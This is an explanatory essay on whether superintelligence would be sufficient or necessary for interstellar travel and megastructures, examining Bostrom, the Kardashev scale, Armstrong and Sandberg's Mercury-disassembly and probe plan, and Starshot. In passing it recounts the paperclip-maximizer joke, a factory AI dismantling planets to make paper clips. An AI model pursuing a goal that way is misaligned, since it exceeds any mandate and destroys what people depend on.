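# Would superintelligence bring interstellar travel and megastructures, and what would the answer show about intelligence?

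## The two claims and the terms they use

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind or system that greatly exceeds the best human thinking in virtually every field. Writers about the far future often connect it with travel between the stars and the building of megastructures, which are artificial objects, or swarms of objects, on the scale of a planet or larger. They usually assume that a civilisation with superintelligence would soon do both, and that no civilisation could do either without it.

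The assumption is common. Tomaswick (2026), in *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox*, reported that the researcher Sergey Ivliev suggested we have not seen advanced aliens because they handed space exploration to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised in 2024 that AI would bring a space colony, a repaired climate and the discovery of all of physics. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, quotes that promise and replies that enthusiasts rarely explain how superhuman abilities would lead to such results. The assumption also appears in a joke. In the website Fourmilab's version, a factory machine ordered to make paper clips takes the planets apart for material, then sends self-reproducing probes to other stars to make paper clips there.

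### Sufficient and necessary

The assumption combines two claims. The sufficiency claim is that a superintelligent civilisation could achieve interstellar travel and build megastructures, and would do both. The necessity claim is that nobody can do either without superintelligence or very large amounts of computation.

Neither claim follows from the other. Flight is a useful comparison, taken from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a philosopher's book about machines that outthink people. Human intelligence was sufficient for flight, since human engineers built aircraft, but it was not necessary, since evolution had already produced birds, bats and insects. Evolution also produced self-repair and immune defence, but human engineers still lag far behind it in both. For starships and Dyson swarms, intelligence could likewise be sufficient, necessary, both or neither.

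| | Necessity claim true | Necessity claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency claim true | Superintelligent civilisations reach the stars and build megastructures. Nobody else can. | Superintelligent civilisations do it, and an ordinary civilisation with enough patience can do it too. |
| Sufficiency claim false | Only a superintelligence could do it, but some superintelligences lack the means or never want to. | Ordinary civilisations can do it, and some superintelligences never do. |

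The bottom left cell includes a special case. If physics rules the feats out altogether, the necessity claim would be trivially true, because nobody could achieve them with or without superintelligence.

The sufficiency claim also has two parts, one about what a civilisation could do and one about what it would do. The first can be true without the second, since a civilisation might be able to build a swarm around its star but see no reason to. Bostrom makes the same distinction for a superintelligence, and treats what it would do as a question about goals.

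### What counts as superintelligence

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". Much of the confidence about starships rests on this step, because it seems to make any design problem solvable eventually.

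Bostrom has defined superintelligence twice. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) described an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which could run on a computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. This definition excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single person does. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's 2014 book defines superintelligence more loosely and splits it into three forms.

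Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a computer emulation of a brain that runs at ten thousand times human speed and would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Such speed would help a great deal with designing a starship but hardly at all with flying it, because the outside world would not speed up to match. The mind would experience a twenty-year flight to a nearby star as 200,000 years, unless it slowed itself down.

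Collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom imagines a "MegaEarth" with a million times our population and today's means of communication. If one Newton or Einstein appears for every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. This may overstate how much a larger population would help. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, objected that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, based on a count from four lists of discoveries. Others in the thread attributed the fall to easy discoveries running out, and nobody there had data that could distinguish between the explanations.

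Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Its advantage over humans is meant to be like the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which no amount of extra time or extra chimpanzees seems to close.

Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time create the other two, so their "indirect reach" is equal. Present-day humans have the same indirect reach if they can eventually build any one of the forms. On this view, an ordinary civilisation might get its Dyson swarm by first building a superintelligence. That would be consistent with the necessity claim, because a superintelligence would still have helped build the swarm.

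Bostrom measures the threshold for collective superintelligence against the early twenty-first century, and adds that today's humanity could pass for something near a superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. A biological civilisation that grew for ten thousand years until it could build a swarm might by then count as a collective superintelligence on size alone. The necessity claim would then be true no matter how the builders thought. The claim is worth testing only if we judge whether a civilisation is superintelligent on grounds other than what it has built.

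### Interstellar travel and megastructures

Interstellar travel comes in grades that differ mostly in what has to happen at the destination. A flyby probe only has to arrive in working order, observe its target and send its findings home. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) reviews the options for such a probe. At the speed of New Horizons, the craft that passed Pluto in 2015, the trip to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, would take about 100,000 years. Project Daedalus, a 1970s design study for a fusion rocket, had a theoretical speed of 12% of the speed of light. Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to push tiny sails with lasers on Earth, might reach 20% and cut the journey to decades.

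A replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe, has a harder task because it must slow down, find raw material at its destination and build copies of itself, which leave for further stars. Its appeal is that the senders pay for only the first few launches. A crewed ship must also stop, and must keep its passengers or their descendants alive on the way.

The necessity claim is much harder to defend for some of these grades than for others. Corbet thinks travel to the nearest stars may well be possible with current technology, though extremely slow and exceptionally challenging. If so, the necessity claim is probably false for flybys, and the remaining dispute is about replicating probes and crewed ships.

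The best-known megastructure is the Dyson sphere. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a species with ever-growing energy needs might end up surrounding its star, and that astronomers could look for the waste heat in the infrared. He meant a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors in orbit that capture much of the star's light. Many readers pictured a solid shell instead. Wright (2020), in a review of the idea, recounts how Dyson corrected them: a shell was mechanically impossible, and the proposal was a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star". Gravity also wouldn't keep a shell centred, because the star's pull on one side of a uniform sphere exactly balances its pull on the other. Without active steering, the shell could drift into the star.

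Astronomers grade such ambitions on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published in 1964. In its usual form, a Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on a planet, Type II the whole output of a star, and Type III the output of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later attached round numbers, 10^16, 10^26 and 10^36 watts, and allowed decimals in between. For a power of P watts, the type is

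K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Humanity used about 1.7 × 10^13 watts in 2015, which gives K ≈ 0.72. Reaching K = 2 would require about six trillion times as much power. At a steady growth rate of 1% a year, that would take roughly 3,000 years. This calculation assumes that growth never stalls, but it makes no assumption about intelligence.

The scale measures only power, so a civilisation that wastes its energy scores the same as one that uses equal power for sophisticated computation. Universe Today quotes this complaint from a writer named Gurovich. Corbet sketches a parallel scale for machine intelligence, running from the level of one individual to that of a planet's population and then a galaxy's, but concedes that it would be much harder to measure. Anyone who holds both the sufficiency claim and the necessity claim expects civilisations to rise on the two scales together.

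### Three strengths of "necessarily"

People who say that a superintelligence would necessarily reach the stars could mean that this is true by definition, that physics guarantees it, or that it is very likely in practice.

Defining a machine as more intelligent than any human does not establish what it would achieve. Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and wrote that an ultraintelligent machine is "by definition" worth far more, though its value might be negative. Good's definition implies that the machine would think better than Keynes, but its worth to the world depends on what happens to its ideas. Similarly, a superintelligence would by definition design a better starship than any human could, but the definition doesn't establish that anyone would find the energy, metal and decades needed to build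 it. If superintelligence were defined as the power to do anything physically possible, the "able to" half of the sufficiency claim would be true for every feat that physics allows, but only because of how the word was defined.

A guarantee from physics is much stronger and harder to establish. Bostrom gives an example in the 1998 essay. If colonists cannot travel faster than light, the volume of space they occupy grows at most with the cube of time. Any exponential eventually overtakes a cube, so available computing power cannot keep doubling forever unless someone finds new physics. To give the necessity claim the same standing, someone would have to show that every possible route to a swarm or a starship takes more information processing than unaided biological minds can supply. For the sufficiency claim, physics can show at most that the feats are possible, not that anyone will want them.

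The remaining sense is likelihood, which most forecasters probably intend. Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so intelligence alone doesn't make a mind want a Dyson swarm for its own sake. But some things, including resources, are useful for almost any goal, so a broad range of intelligent agents is likely to pursue them. This argument is about tendencies, so one superintelligence that never expanded into space would not refute it.

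### Computation, broad and narrow

The necessity claim is about large amounts of computation, a term that also has two senses. In the broad sense, computation is any physical processing of information, including what brains, cells and markets do. Seeing a kitchen table is an example. Bostrom points out that rebuilding a three-dimensional scene from the flat patterns of light on the retinas takes a massive amount of computation, and that people find it effortless because dedicated nerve circuits do it unconsciously. In the narrow sense, computation is explicit calculation by machines built for the purpose, such as a phone working out the quickest way to the station.

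In the broad sense, it is close to trivial that the feats need computation, because everything that could conceivably build a starship processes information somewhere, if only in its cells. How much computation they need is still an open question. In the narrow sense, the claim is bold, because it implies that a civilisation of brilliant biologists with no computers could never achieve these feats.

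An uncomputed strategy is a course of action that works even though no agent figured it out in advance. For example, a newborn baby sucks when something touches the roof of its mouth. Neither the baby nor anyone else reasoned out this response; natural selection favored infants that had it. The Moon's orbit is an example that involves no nerves, since the Moon stays up without anyone steering it.

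Simulating natural selection would take a great deal of computation, but that doesn't show that natural selection is itself a computation in the broad sense. Bostrom estimates that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to re-run a billion years of nervous-system evolution within a year. Predicting exactly where a falling leaf will land also takes heavy calculation, even though the leaf's fall isn't a computation. Even if evolution does count as computation, it had no plan, and a strategy is uncomputed if no plan produced it.

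### What would count as evidence

Evidence for the "able to" half of the sufficiency claim comes mainly from exploratory engineering, the practice of working out what known physics permits and future engineers could plausibly build, without building it. A design that works on paper with energy and materials to spare supports the claim, while a constraint that thinking cannot ease, such as a slow experiment or a shortage of some element, weakens it. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Ho (2026) calls for this sort of work by urging futurists to think harder about what it takes to build a Dyson sphere. The method is limited because, as Bostrom noted in 1998 about computer hardware, feasibility studies show at best what will happen if people want it, and not when.

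The "would" half needs either evidence about motives or examples, and the sky is currently the only place to look for examples. A confirmed Dyson swarm would show that somebody had both the means and the motive. Corbet, who argues that other civilisations have neither, accepts that such a discovery would disprove his view. Confirmation would take more than an unexplained excess of infrared light, which Dyson warned "would not by itself imply that extraterrestrial intelligence had been found". Failure to find megastructures counts against the claim only to the extent that superintelligent civilisations exist to build them, and nobody knows whether any do.

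The necessity claim is easier to refute than to support. One counterexample would refute it, such as a workable plan for a replicating probe that human-level engineers could carry out with modest computers, or a swarm whose members avoid collisions without central control. Supporting it would require finding a step that every design must include and showing that no organisation of ordinary minds could manage it. Even the discovery of an alien swarm would be little help, because we could estimate from its heat how much power the builders used but would learn almost nothing about how they thought.

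## What known physics allows

The term exploratory engineering comes from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular nanotechnology. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his account of the method, which resembles the first phase of ordinary engineering design but serves a different purpose. His example is the space rocket. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the expertise or metalworking ability to build a large one, but engineers understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures fairly well. Those who did the calculations were confident that a multistage chemical rocket could reach orbit, decades before one did.

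The method suits questions of possibility because one workable design is enough to show that something can be done. Later engineers may well find a better design, so the first sets a lower limit on what they could do. Failing to find a design doesn't prove that none exists.

Physical possibility doesn't determine when a feat will be achieved. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepted most of Drexler's physics but pointed out that it is consistent with a few more centuries of steady progress, or with millennia of progress at a tenth of that rate. His own guess was one to three centuries until full nanotechnology. A commenter replied that this was about right if human minds did the work, but that machine intelligence could speed things up. If so, a superintelligence could bring a feat forward by centuries without changing whether it is possible.

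### A plan to reach every galaxy

The most detailed exercise of this kind is *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which works out how humanity could send replicating probes to every galaxy still within reach. The plan is to take the planet Mercury apart, turn it into a Dyson swarm and use the swarm's power to fire probes from fixed launchers. Each probe coasts to another galaxy, brakes with a rocket, lands on an asteroid and starts copying itself. The sufficiency claim is only about travel between stars, but Armstrong and Sandberg argue that travel between galaxies differs mainly in taking longer, so a design that can cross between galaxies should be able to cross between stars too.

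Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humans will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature. They consider self-replicating machines and AI plausible within a few millennia because bacteria already copy themselves and brains already think, and they would accept programmed cells or modified animal brains in place of computers. They also assume that any task that can be performed can be automated, including building new factories. A project's size would then not be an obstacle, given enough time and energy.

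The first assumption provides weaker support than it appears to, because the self-copying things found in nature copy themselves in soil, water or other living bodies. No known organism grows on a bare asteroid.

### Thirty grams or 500 tonnes

The replicator is the part that does the copying, and most of the later numbers depend on its mass. Armstrong and Sandberg take their upper bound on that mass from a self-reproducing probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980. Its replicator would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would gather fusion fuel so slowly. At the other extreme, one proposed molecular assembler would weigh about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, but nobody knows how to build it.

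For something in between, Armstrong and Sandberg turn to biology. An *E. coli* bacterium weighs 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms and copies itself robustly. The smallest acorn weighs about a gram, and they describe it as a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. Unlike an acorn, their replicator would have to move about and extract materials from rock, so they allow it 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Experimenters have already stored data in DNA at 6 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, and they expect the AI and all its blueprints to fit in a few grams.

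So 30 grams is an educated guess by analogy, not a figure based on a parts list. An acorn also gets its carbon from the air and needs no furnace, while the replicator must somehow turn asteroid rock into lasers, solar panels and eventually launchers.

### The cost of stopping

Launching from a fixed gun spares the probe from carrying fuel for the outward acceleration, but it still has to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg use the relativistic rocket equation:

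Δv = c · tanh[(w/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the change in speed, c is the speed of light, w is the effective exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ is the mass left afterwards. The exhaust speed depends on η, the fraction of the fuel's mass that the engine turns into energy:

w/c = √(2η − η²)

In the fusion version of the probe, deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen) fuse to make helium. The reaction turns 0.375% of the fuel's mass into energy. Armstrong and Sandberg take off a twentieth for the engine and structure, which leaves η = 0.00356 and an exhaust speed of 0.0843c. Turning the equation round gives the launch mass for a probe that must slow down from 80% of light speed:

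m₀/m₁ = exp[artanh(0.8) / 0.0843] = exp(1.0986 / 0.0843) ≈ 457,000

Thirty grams times 457,000 is just under 14 tonnes, which they round up to 15.

This result is fragile because the rocket equation is exponential. Halving the exhaust speed squares the mass ratio, so the same 30 grams would need about 6 million tonnes at launch. In Muehlhauser's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg called the equation his least favourite in physics. An exhaust speed of 0.0843c is generous, because it requires nearly all the reaction's energy to end up in the exhaust, and about four-fifths of that energy leaves with a neutron, which magnetic fields can't steer. The rocket must also consume its own engine as it slows, until only the replicator remains.

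Fuel decay is also a problem. Half of any stock of tritium decays every 12 years, so a probe that coasts for a billion years would have to breed its tritium on arrival or burn something else. The problem is milder for the fission version, because half of its uranium-235 decays every 700 million years.

However, Armstrong and Sandberg left out some methods that could greatly reduce the fuel needed for braking. One is a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field drags against charged particles in space. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin had estimated that such a sail would slow a probe from 99% of light speed to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries.

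### Dust

At these speeds a speck of dust can destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine one sturdy enough to survive 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade blast. At 99% of light speed, a grain of 1.5 × 10⁻¹² kilograms hits that hard. They add no shielding, and instead send enough probes that one should get through. The number needed for each target is

R = exp(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the most distant targets, about 4.09 billion parsecs away (a parsec is 3.26 light years), and a front of one square centimetre, R comes to 30.7. They round it up to 40. At 80% or 50% of light speed fewer grains are dangerous and the reachable distances are shorter, so R is below 2 and a pair of probes is enough.

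The doubtful term in this formula is A, the area of the probe's front. A fifteen-tonne probe as dense as water, with a front of one square centimetre, would be a needle 150 kilometres long. Sandberg acknowledged to Muehlhauser that making a probe thinner helps only until it is so long that dust starts hitting it from the side. A more compact probe with a front of one square metre would multiply the exponent by 10,000. Even at 80% of light speed, the exponent would then be in the thousands for the furthest targets. No number of launches could make up for that, so the heavier probes need shielding.

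Travel within a galaxy covers shorter distances than travel between galaxies but encounters more dust. Sandberg put the dust density there at up to a few million times the density outside. At 99% of light speed, this cuts the safe distance for a probe with a frontal area of one square centimetre to around a thousand parsecs, a range that still includes a great many stars. For a frontal area of one square metre, the safe distance would be a tenth of a parsec, less than a tenth of the way to Proxima Centauri. Slower probes can safely travel farther, especially below 10% of light speed, and Sandberg thought slower travel might be acceptable to a civilisation that isn't competing with others. An unpublished analysis also persuaded him that shielding could work well enough for interstellar travel if engineers can build with atomic precision.

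An armoured probe carrying a one-tonne payload at 90% of light speed would need roughly 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and supporting equipment: sensors to spot large obstacles, lasers to ionise dust, a magnetic field to push the ionised dust aside, and a long plug of solid material in front to protect against whatever gets through. Fusion rockets would be impractical for stopping the probe because each tonne of payload would require 38 million tonnes at launch, so it would have to brake with a magnetic sail. Its electronics would also have to work, or repair themselves, for billions of years. A cautious planner might send 100 to 1,000 of these probes to each galaxy.

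A Dyson swarm could power even this heavier design, and the extra mass matters far more for the engineering than for the energy supply. At Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies, launching a thousand 50-tonne probes at each of a billion galaxies would take a full swarm about three years.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg propose a swarm of mirrors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun to focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere of that radius, would amount to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The collectors would need coordination to avoid collisions, but Armstrong and Sandberg do not regard this as a major difficulty.

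Lifting the whole planet out of its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. No initial power plant could supply that, so the plan relies on feedback, in which the first collectors power the mining of material for more collectors. Five assumptions set the pace:

- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as usable power.
- Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
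- A tenth of the power lifts material into space, and the rest goes on processing it or is lost.
- Turning material into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

By a rough calculation, six five-year cycles are enough to grow from one square kilometre of collectors to a full swarm. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, and the first square kilometre converts a third of it, or 3 billion watts. A tenth of that power lifts about 5 million tonnes in five years, at nine megajoules per kilogram. Half of this material makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own model, the process takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

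As they point out, the details have little effect on whether the swarm gets built, because growth is exponential. The details have more effect on when it is finished. If each cycle took fifty years, the job would take between two and three centuries. The calculation tracks only energy and material. Mines, factories and launchers would also have to multiply several hundredfold every five years, and the assumption about automation covers this.

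### Waste heat

The last four years have a serious problem. Lifting most of Mercury in that time takes about 10²² watts on average. Since only a tenth of the power does the lifting, the planet receives about 10²³ watts, and most of this ends up as heat. Spread over Mercury's surface of 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres, the heat comes to roughly 10⁹ watts per square metre. A body that loses heat only by radiating it settles at a temperature of

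T = (P / σA)^(1/4)

where P is the heat in watts, A is the surface area and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. This gives about 11,500 K, twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. The machines would be gas long before then.

Mirrors alone couldn't deliver this much power, because no arrangement of mirrors can make a target hotter than the source of the light, and each square metre of the Sun's surface gives off only about 6 × 10⁷ watts. The swarm would have to turn sunlight into electricity first and then transmit the power as, say, microwaves. That is physically possible, but heat at the receiving end would still be a problem.

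The blogger thequantummilkman raised the same objection in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. Tantalum hafnium carbide, the solid with the highest melting point, melts at around 4,000 K, and iron and silicates melt at around 2,000 K. Refrigeration doesn't help, because the hot side of the refrigerator would melt too. Keeping the surface below a given temperature limits how fast it can radiate heat, which sets a minimum time for disassembling the planet. The table gives that minimum for two cases. In the first, thequantummilkman's generous assumption, the waste heat equals the energy spent on lifting. In the second, nine-tenths of the power becomes heat, which is close to Armstrong and Sandberg's figures.

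| Highest surface temperature | Heat equals lifting energy | Nine-tenths of power becomes heat |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K | 50 years | 470 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 2,000 K | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 1,000 K | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |

These figures are rough because they assume the planet keeps its full size. Even so, 31 years looks far too short unless the builders release the heat somewhere else.

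thequantummilkman went through several ways round the problem. Dumping the heat into the planet's interior fails at high power, because the Sun's full output would warm all of Mercury by more than a degree per second, and heat travels through rock very slowly anyway. Mining asteroids is more promising, because small scattered bodies have a lot of surface for their mass and shed heat more easily. The asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, though, so this works only if the collectors can be much lighter.

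The swarm's collectors could probably be much thinner. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves think the most likely structure is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. That film would be 500 times thinner than their half-millimetre sheet. Enough iron film to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh about 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, a seventh of the asteroid belt. If the film, struts and engines together took 1% of Mercury, the lifting energy would fall to 1.7% of the original figure. At 2,000 K, the heat limit would then be between 14 and 130 years. The heat objection therefore seriously weakens the timetable, but hardly affects the claim that a swarm is possible.

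### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm powers launchers that turn half the energy they receive into motion. They favour coilguns, which use a row of electromagnets to pull a projectile along without touching it. The table gives their results for three braking rockets. The launch times apply if the whole swarm is used only for launching.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
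|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | 50% of c | 80% of c | 99% of c |
| Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to launch them all | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Same, with a 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the paper's title refers to the light fusion case. The kinetic energy of those 1.5 billion probes is 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules, which humanity would need about 2.5 billion years to supply at its 2015 rate of energy use. A single probe carries 9 × 10²⁰ joules, or about twenty months of energy use at that rate. That is an enormous amount for one launch, but supplying it doesn't require a Dyson swarm.

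The launcher deserves more attention than it gets. To bring a probe to 80% of light speed over the distance between the Earth and the Sun, a coilgun would have to accelerate it at about 40,000 times Earth's gravity. At 100 times Earth's gravity, the gun would have to be about 400 times as long as that distance. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that they did not examine the launcher in technical detail and that they rely on the existence of many other proposals. Sandberg later told Muehlhauser that lasers might turn out to be the best launchers.

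They named dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points of the design. In the interview, Sandberg called it practically irrelevant whether the launches take 15 years or six hours, which seems fair for journeys of billions of years. He was more concerned about the heavy, 500-tonne replicator, because launching it to every target would take a billion years if the fusion engine performed 45% worse than they assumed. He advised critics to look for fundamental limits on efficiency or on how small a payload can be.

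### How fast anything has gone

The fastest spacecraft so far is the Parker Solar Probe, which NASA (2025) clocked at 687,000 kilometres per hour, or 0.064% of the speed of light, on its closest passes by the Sun. At that speed the trip to Proxima Centauri would take about 6,700 years, but the probe reaches that speed only by falling towards the Sun and couldn't maintain it on the way out. The Daedalus fusion rocket, at its theoretical 12% of light speed, would be nearly 190 times faster, and Starshot, at 20%, would be over 300 times faster.

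Starshot is the only one of these interstellar proposals that has had a recent research programme. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* describes the plan, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016 with a pledge of $100 million. For ten minutes, lasers with a combined power of 100 gigawatts would push a craft about as heavy as a paper clip. Its sail would be four metres across, weigh a gram and endure 40,000 times Earth's gravity.

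The difficulties are in engineering and cost. Researchers have combined tens of lasers in the laboratory, but the full array would also have to correct for atmospheric distortion millions of times a second. Kelvin Long, a physicist who worked on the project, said that lasers cost about $100 per watt and that the price would have to fall to between one and five cents. That would reduce the cost of 100 gigawatts of lasers from about $10 trillion to between $1 billion and $5 billion. Long also called communication with Earth the "elephant in the room", and thought a launch might be 30 or 40 years away.

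Starshot is now on hold, as its executive director, Pete Worden, told Scientific American by email. The magazine presented the plan as abandoned, but Benford (2026), who led the project's sail team, disputed this in *Starshot is a Success Part I*. Benford wrote that Starshot paused in 2024 to reorganise and look for wider support, and that its first phase had met its goal of looking for problems that could stop the project and finding credible solutions to them. In both accounts, the researchers found nothing that rules out the basic plan. But Benford rates the solutions at only the second of the nine levels that engineers use to grade a technology's readiness, which means they are concepts that nobody has yet confirmed by experiment.

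### Calculated and assumed

The rocket equation and the formulas for a probe's kinetic energy and the heat a surface can radiate are well tested, and anyone can redo Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations. Their inputs vary greatly in quality. Mercury's mass has been measured. The dust density outside galaxies is an estimate, and nobody has measured how common the larger, more dangerous grains are between the stars. The launcher's efficiency is an extrapolation from small devices.

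The replicator differs from the other assumptions because all the other results depend on it. The probes are useless without it, and building the swarm requires something very similar, since mining Mercury needs an industry that multiplies itself. The replicator's mass matters little. Increasing it from 30 grams to 500 tonnes, a factor of 17 million, raises the time required from six hours to 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the age of a galaxy.

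The dependence is even plainer for travel between neighbouring stars. A fusion rocket that only had to stop from 10% of light speed would need a mass ratio of about 3.3. A 30-gram replicator could then set out in a 100-gram probe with a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about what a one-gigawatt power station produces in half a day, though nobody knows how to make a fusion engine that weighs a few grams. A 500-tonne replicator would need a probe of about 1,600 tonnes and well over a year of the world's energy use. A civilisation not much richer than ours could supply the energy in either case. The missing part is the machine that can turn an asteroid into a copy of itself.

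*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) lists what engineers would still have to develop to build that machine: mining and manufacturing methods general enough to make a wide range of components, automation of each step, and coordination of the whole supply chain. Its introduction says that nobody seemed to have assessed whether current and near-future technology could build it. Earlier reviews had concluded that the main challenges were low computing power and immature AI.

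That last finding gives the necessity claim some support, since it suggests that replicating probes can't be built until computing improves, but it doesn't show how much improvement is needed. Armstrong and Sandberg describe Freitas's 500-tonne design as needing only basic AI, and they never specify how intelligent their own 30-gram replicator must be. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that general AI could presumably run the whole operation but that something less might be adequate, and he listed the question among those still to be studied. He rated the priority of each question with up to three stars, giving three to dust and one to the AI needs of space mining.

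## Whether enough intelligence would be sufficient

Known physics seems to allow both replicating probes and Dyson swarms, but nobody has designed the machine that would copy itself from asteroid rock. To conclude that a superintelligent civilisation would build these things anyway, someone has to accept five premises:

1. The feat is physically possible.
2. A superintelligence would find a workable design.
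3. It could test and build the design in a reasonable time.
4. It would command enough matter, energy and machinery.
5. It would choose to build.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so a reader can find each one likely and still doubt it. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about a third. The premise about possibility concerns physics, and the one about choice concerns motives. The other three, about design, testing and resources, concern what intelligence can achieve.

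### A year or two

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for AI forecasts, expects the technology to arrive very quickly. In a passage that Ho quotes, Cotra predicts that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent things radically faster than humans could, including more powerful successors to themselves. They would likely develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology "a year or two into this process". In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (2026), Cotra also saw a pretty good chance of about 10,000 years of progress by 2050. Over 25 years, that would be an average speed-up of 400 times.

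Ho, who writes for the research group Epoch AI, splits the year-or-two forecast into two claims. The first is that AIs will improve very fast once they do all AI research themselves, which Ho finds quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AIs could then produce starships or nanotechnology within a couple of years. That would be true if a shortage of very good workers were the main obstacle to new technology, but Ho complains that hardly anyone has checked whether it is. Forecasters have thought carefully about how capable AIs might become, but not about how difficult any particular technology is to develop.

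Ho proposes a method with three steps:

1. Pick one technology and define it concretely. Ho's example is a replicating probe that launches its copies at a large fraction of light speed.
2. State some assumptions about the AI. For instance, each AI might be able to do any job that a remote worker can do, while running on a single H100, a chip common in data centres. The assumptions could also cover how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control.
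3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Changing the assumptions and repeating the estimate then shows which ones matter.

Ho could think of only one public analysis built on explicit assumptions about AI, a study of solar power by the physicist Damon Binder. The other work that some people will cite falls short. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for reaching other galaxies comes closest, but they didn't build it on such assumptions. Economists have estimated how AI might affect GDP, but even a hundredfold rise wouldn't show whether anyone had reached the stars. Other writers point out that a population of fruit flies can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply that fast but is weak evidence about factories.

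Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such estimates. Ho replies that they have worked before. Like Drexler, Ho cites rockets. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that a rocket could reach space, 41 years before one did. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years in advance. Ho admits to selecting these examples, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

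Critics might also say that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Ho responds by modeling something weaker, a billion AIs as good as the top human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs could too. I. J. Good's idea of machines that design better machines strengthens this argument, since the AIs would not stay at expert level for long. But if the billion expert-level AIs would fail, a superintelligence might still succeed, so the method can support the sufficiency claim but can't refute it.

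### Finding a design

Bostrom gives a general reason to expect that someone would find a design. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he proposes the technological completion conjecture: if research and development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, a civilisation that neglects a technology for a century will still get it eventually, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made it easy.

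Bostrom doesn't present this as a logical truth. A technology could be consistent with physics but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. A civilisation could also continue its research indefinitely without developing some technology within its reach.

The conjecture applies only if research efforts don't cease, and they could end because of extinction, collapse, a lasting ban or loss of interest. A longer project gives each of these more time to happen. If the chance of a permanent end to research is 0.1% a year, a fifty-year project has a 95% chance of finishing before research ends, but a 3,000-year project has only a 5% chance. The conjecture also has no deadline, so it can't support a forecast of a year or two. It is about capabilities, so a civilisation that could build a Dyson swarm but never did would not be a counterexample.

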